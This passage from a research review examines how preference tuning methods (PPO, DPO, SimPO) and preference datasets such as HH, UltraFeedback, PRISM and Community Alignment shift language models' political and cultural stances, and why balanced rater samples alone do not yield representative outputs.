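Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with Anthropic's HH data and with UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons. They tried PPO (the reinforcement learning method of classic RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. They conclude that preference tuning on such data changes values little, if at all, but their UltraFeedback figures support this less clearly. The table shows how the probability of each kind of reply changed.

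| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

It would be fairer to call a change of 0.27 "smaller than the effect of WildChat" than "minimal", since it is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. Neutral replies became less likely in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the probability they lost went to support, but with DPO much of it went to opposition, especially on immigration and climate change.

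According to Bhatia and colleagues, the effect was modest because the preferred and rejected replies in both datasets usually took similar stances and differed in style, tone or length. If a rater chooses between a long and a short reply that both support immigration, for example, a model can learn little from that choice about which stance to take.

A test of this explanation used 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. In one version of the data the supportive reply was always labelled as preferred, and in the other the opposing reply was. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 with the first version but moved the model only partway to opposition with the second. SimPO raised support by 0.15 with the first version. PPO changed almost nothing with either, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting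 point.

The earlier formula roughly predicts the lopsided result for DPO. A reward that multiplies a stance's odds by four raises its probability from 55% to 83%, but from 10% to only 31%. Preference tuning can therefore make an existing leaning dominant much more easily than it can reverse one, and instruction tuning has usually set the leaning by then.

The models had at most eight billion parameters and public training data, and a company's private preference comparisons may contain sharper political contrasts. The study also measured the models' stances on topics without comparing them with any population's, so it shows when a model's answers change but not which group's opinions they move towards.

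### Why representative raters are not enough

Recruiting a better sample of raters can solve only part of the problem. PRISM was an attempt to do this, with 1,500 raters from many countries and subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity for the United States and Britain. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary preference data also lacks many of the replies that people would choose.

To find out which replies people want from a chatbot, the study first had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people to match the adult populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants each saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked one of four replies per request. One reply leaned towards one end of a scale of values, another towards the opposite end, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply. The main analysis used the two dimensions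 of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map.

In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each quarter of the map. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies fell on the secular, self-expressive side. The region these replies occupied covered only 41% of people's scores. Even when a model wrote four replies to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

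Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss", and the rater would like a reply that draws on religious faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, the rater picks the best secular one, and the data record a preference for it. Survey researchers would recognise this as measurement error, because a questionnaire can't record an answer it leaves out, however good the sample.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether tuning could overcome the problem. They had GPT-4o choose between replies to PRISM's requests according to a single value, for example by always picking the more traditional reply. When it chose among PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 models, the tuned models' replies hardly beat the untuned models' replies on that value. When it chose by the same rule among four replies that one model had written to "represent diverse values", the tuned models won 70%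 to 90% of the comparisons.

The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, which is much larger than PRISM and far less English.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in balanced subsets | none | 473 | 2,215 |

A balanced sample is not necessarily representative. The raters came from a data-labelling platform, and Zhang and colleagues avoid calling them representative, although they use the word for the YouGov sample. The datasets also cover a limited range of countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, and Community Alignment covers only five countries.

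Even a perfect sample of raters and a full range of replies would not guarantee a model whose answers vary as much as people's do. Suppose 60% of a representative sample prefer one reply and 40% prefer another. A reward model that learns this exactly gives the first reply an advantage of 0.41. If the language model starts at 50/50, tuning with β = 1 yields 60/40, but β = 4 yields 84/16, which is far more one-sided than the raters were.

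### Different models, different directions

Tuning pushes different models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?*, tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to put a personal preference before a local custom, such as waiting for an Indian host to begin a meal, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so. The tuned Mistral followed the custom almost every time, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it.

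In the evidence from American politics, the three families whose tuned versions all ended up near the Strong Democrats were Falcon, Llama and Qwen. They did not include either of the families that moved towards custom, so a wider selection of families might have agreed less. But the two tests measure different things, and a model could become both more respectful of table manners and more liberal on health care.

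Tuning also leaves many answers unchanged. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B to place the Republican and Democratic parties on ten issues from the American National Election Studies. The two versions gave the same answer in 8 of 20 cases. These questions test what a model has learned about the parties, which developers have less reason to change through tuning than the opinions the model expresses.

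Jeoung and colleagues found that when the base and chat versions differed, the chat version more often exaggerated the Republicans' position, and they suggest that RLHF may strengthen political stereotypes. Twenty answers from one model are weak evidence for that, and some of them suggest the opposite. For example, Democrats placed themselves at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). The base version put their party at 1, and the chat version put it at 3.
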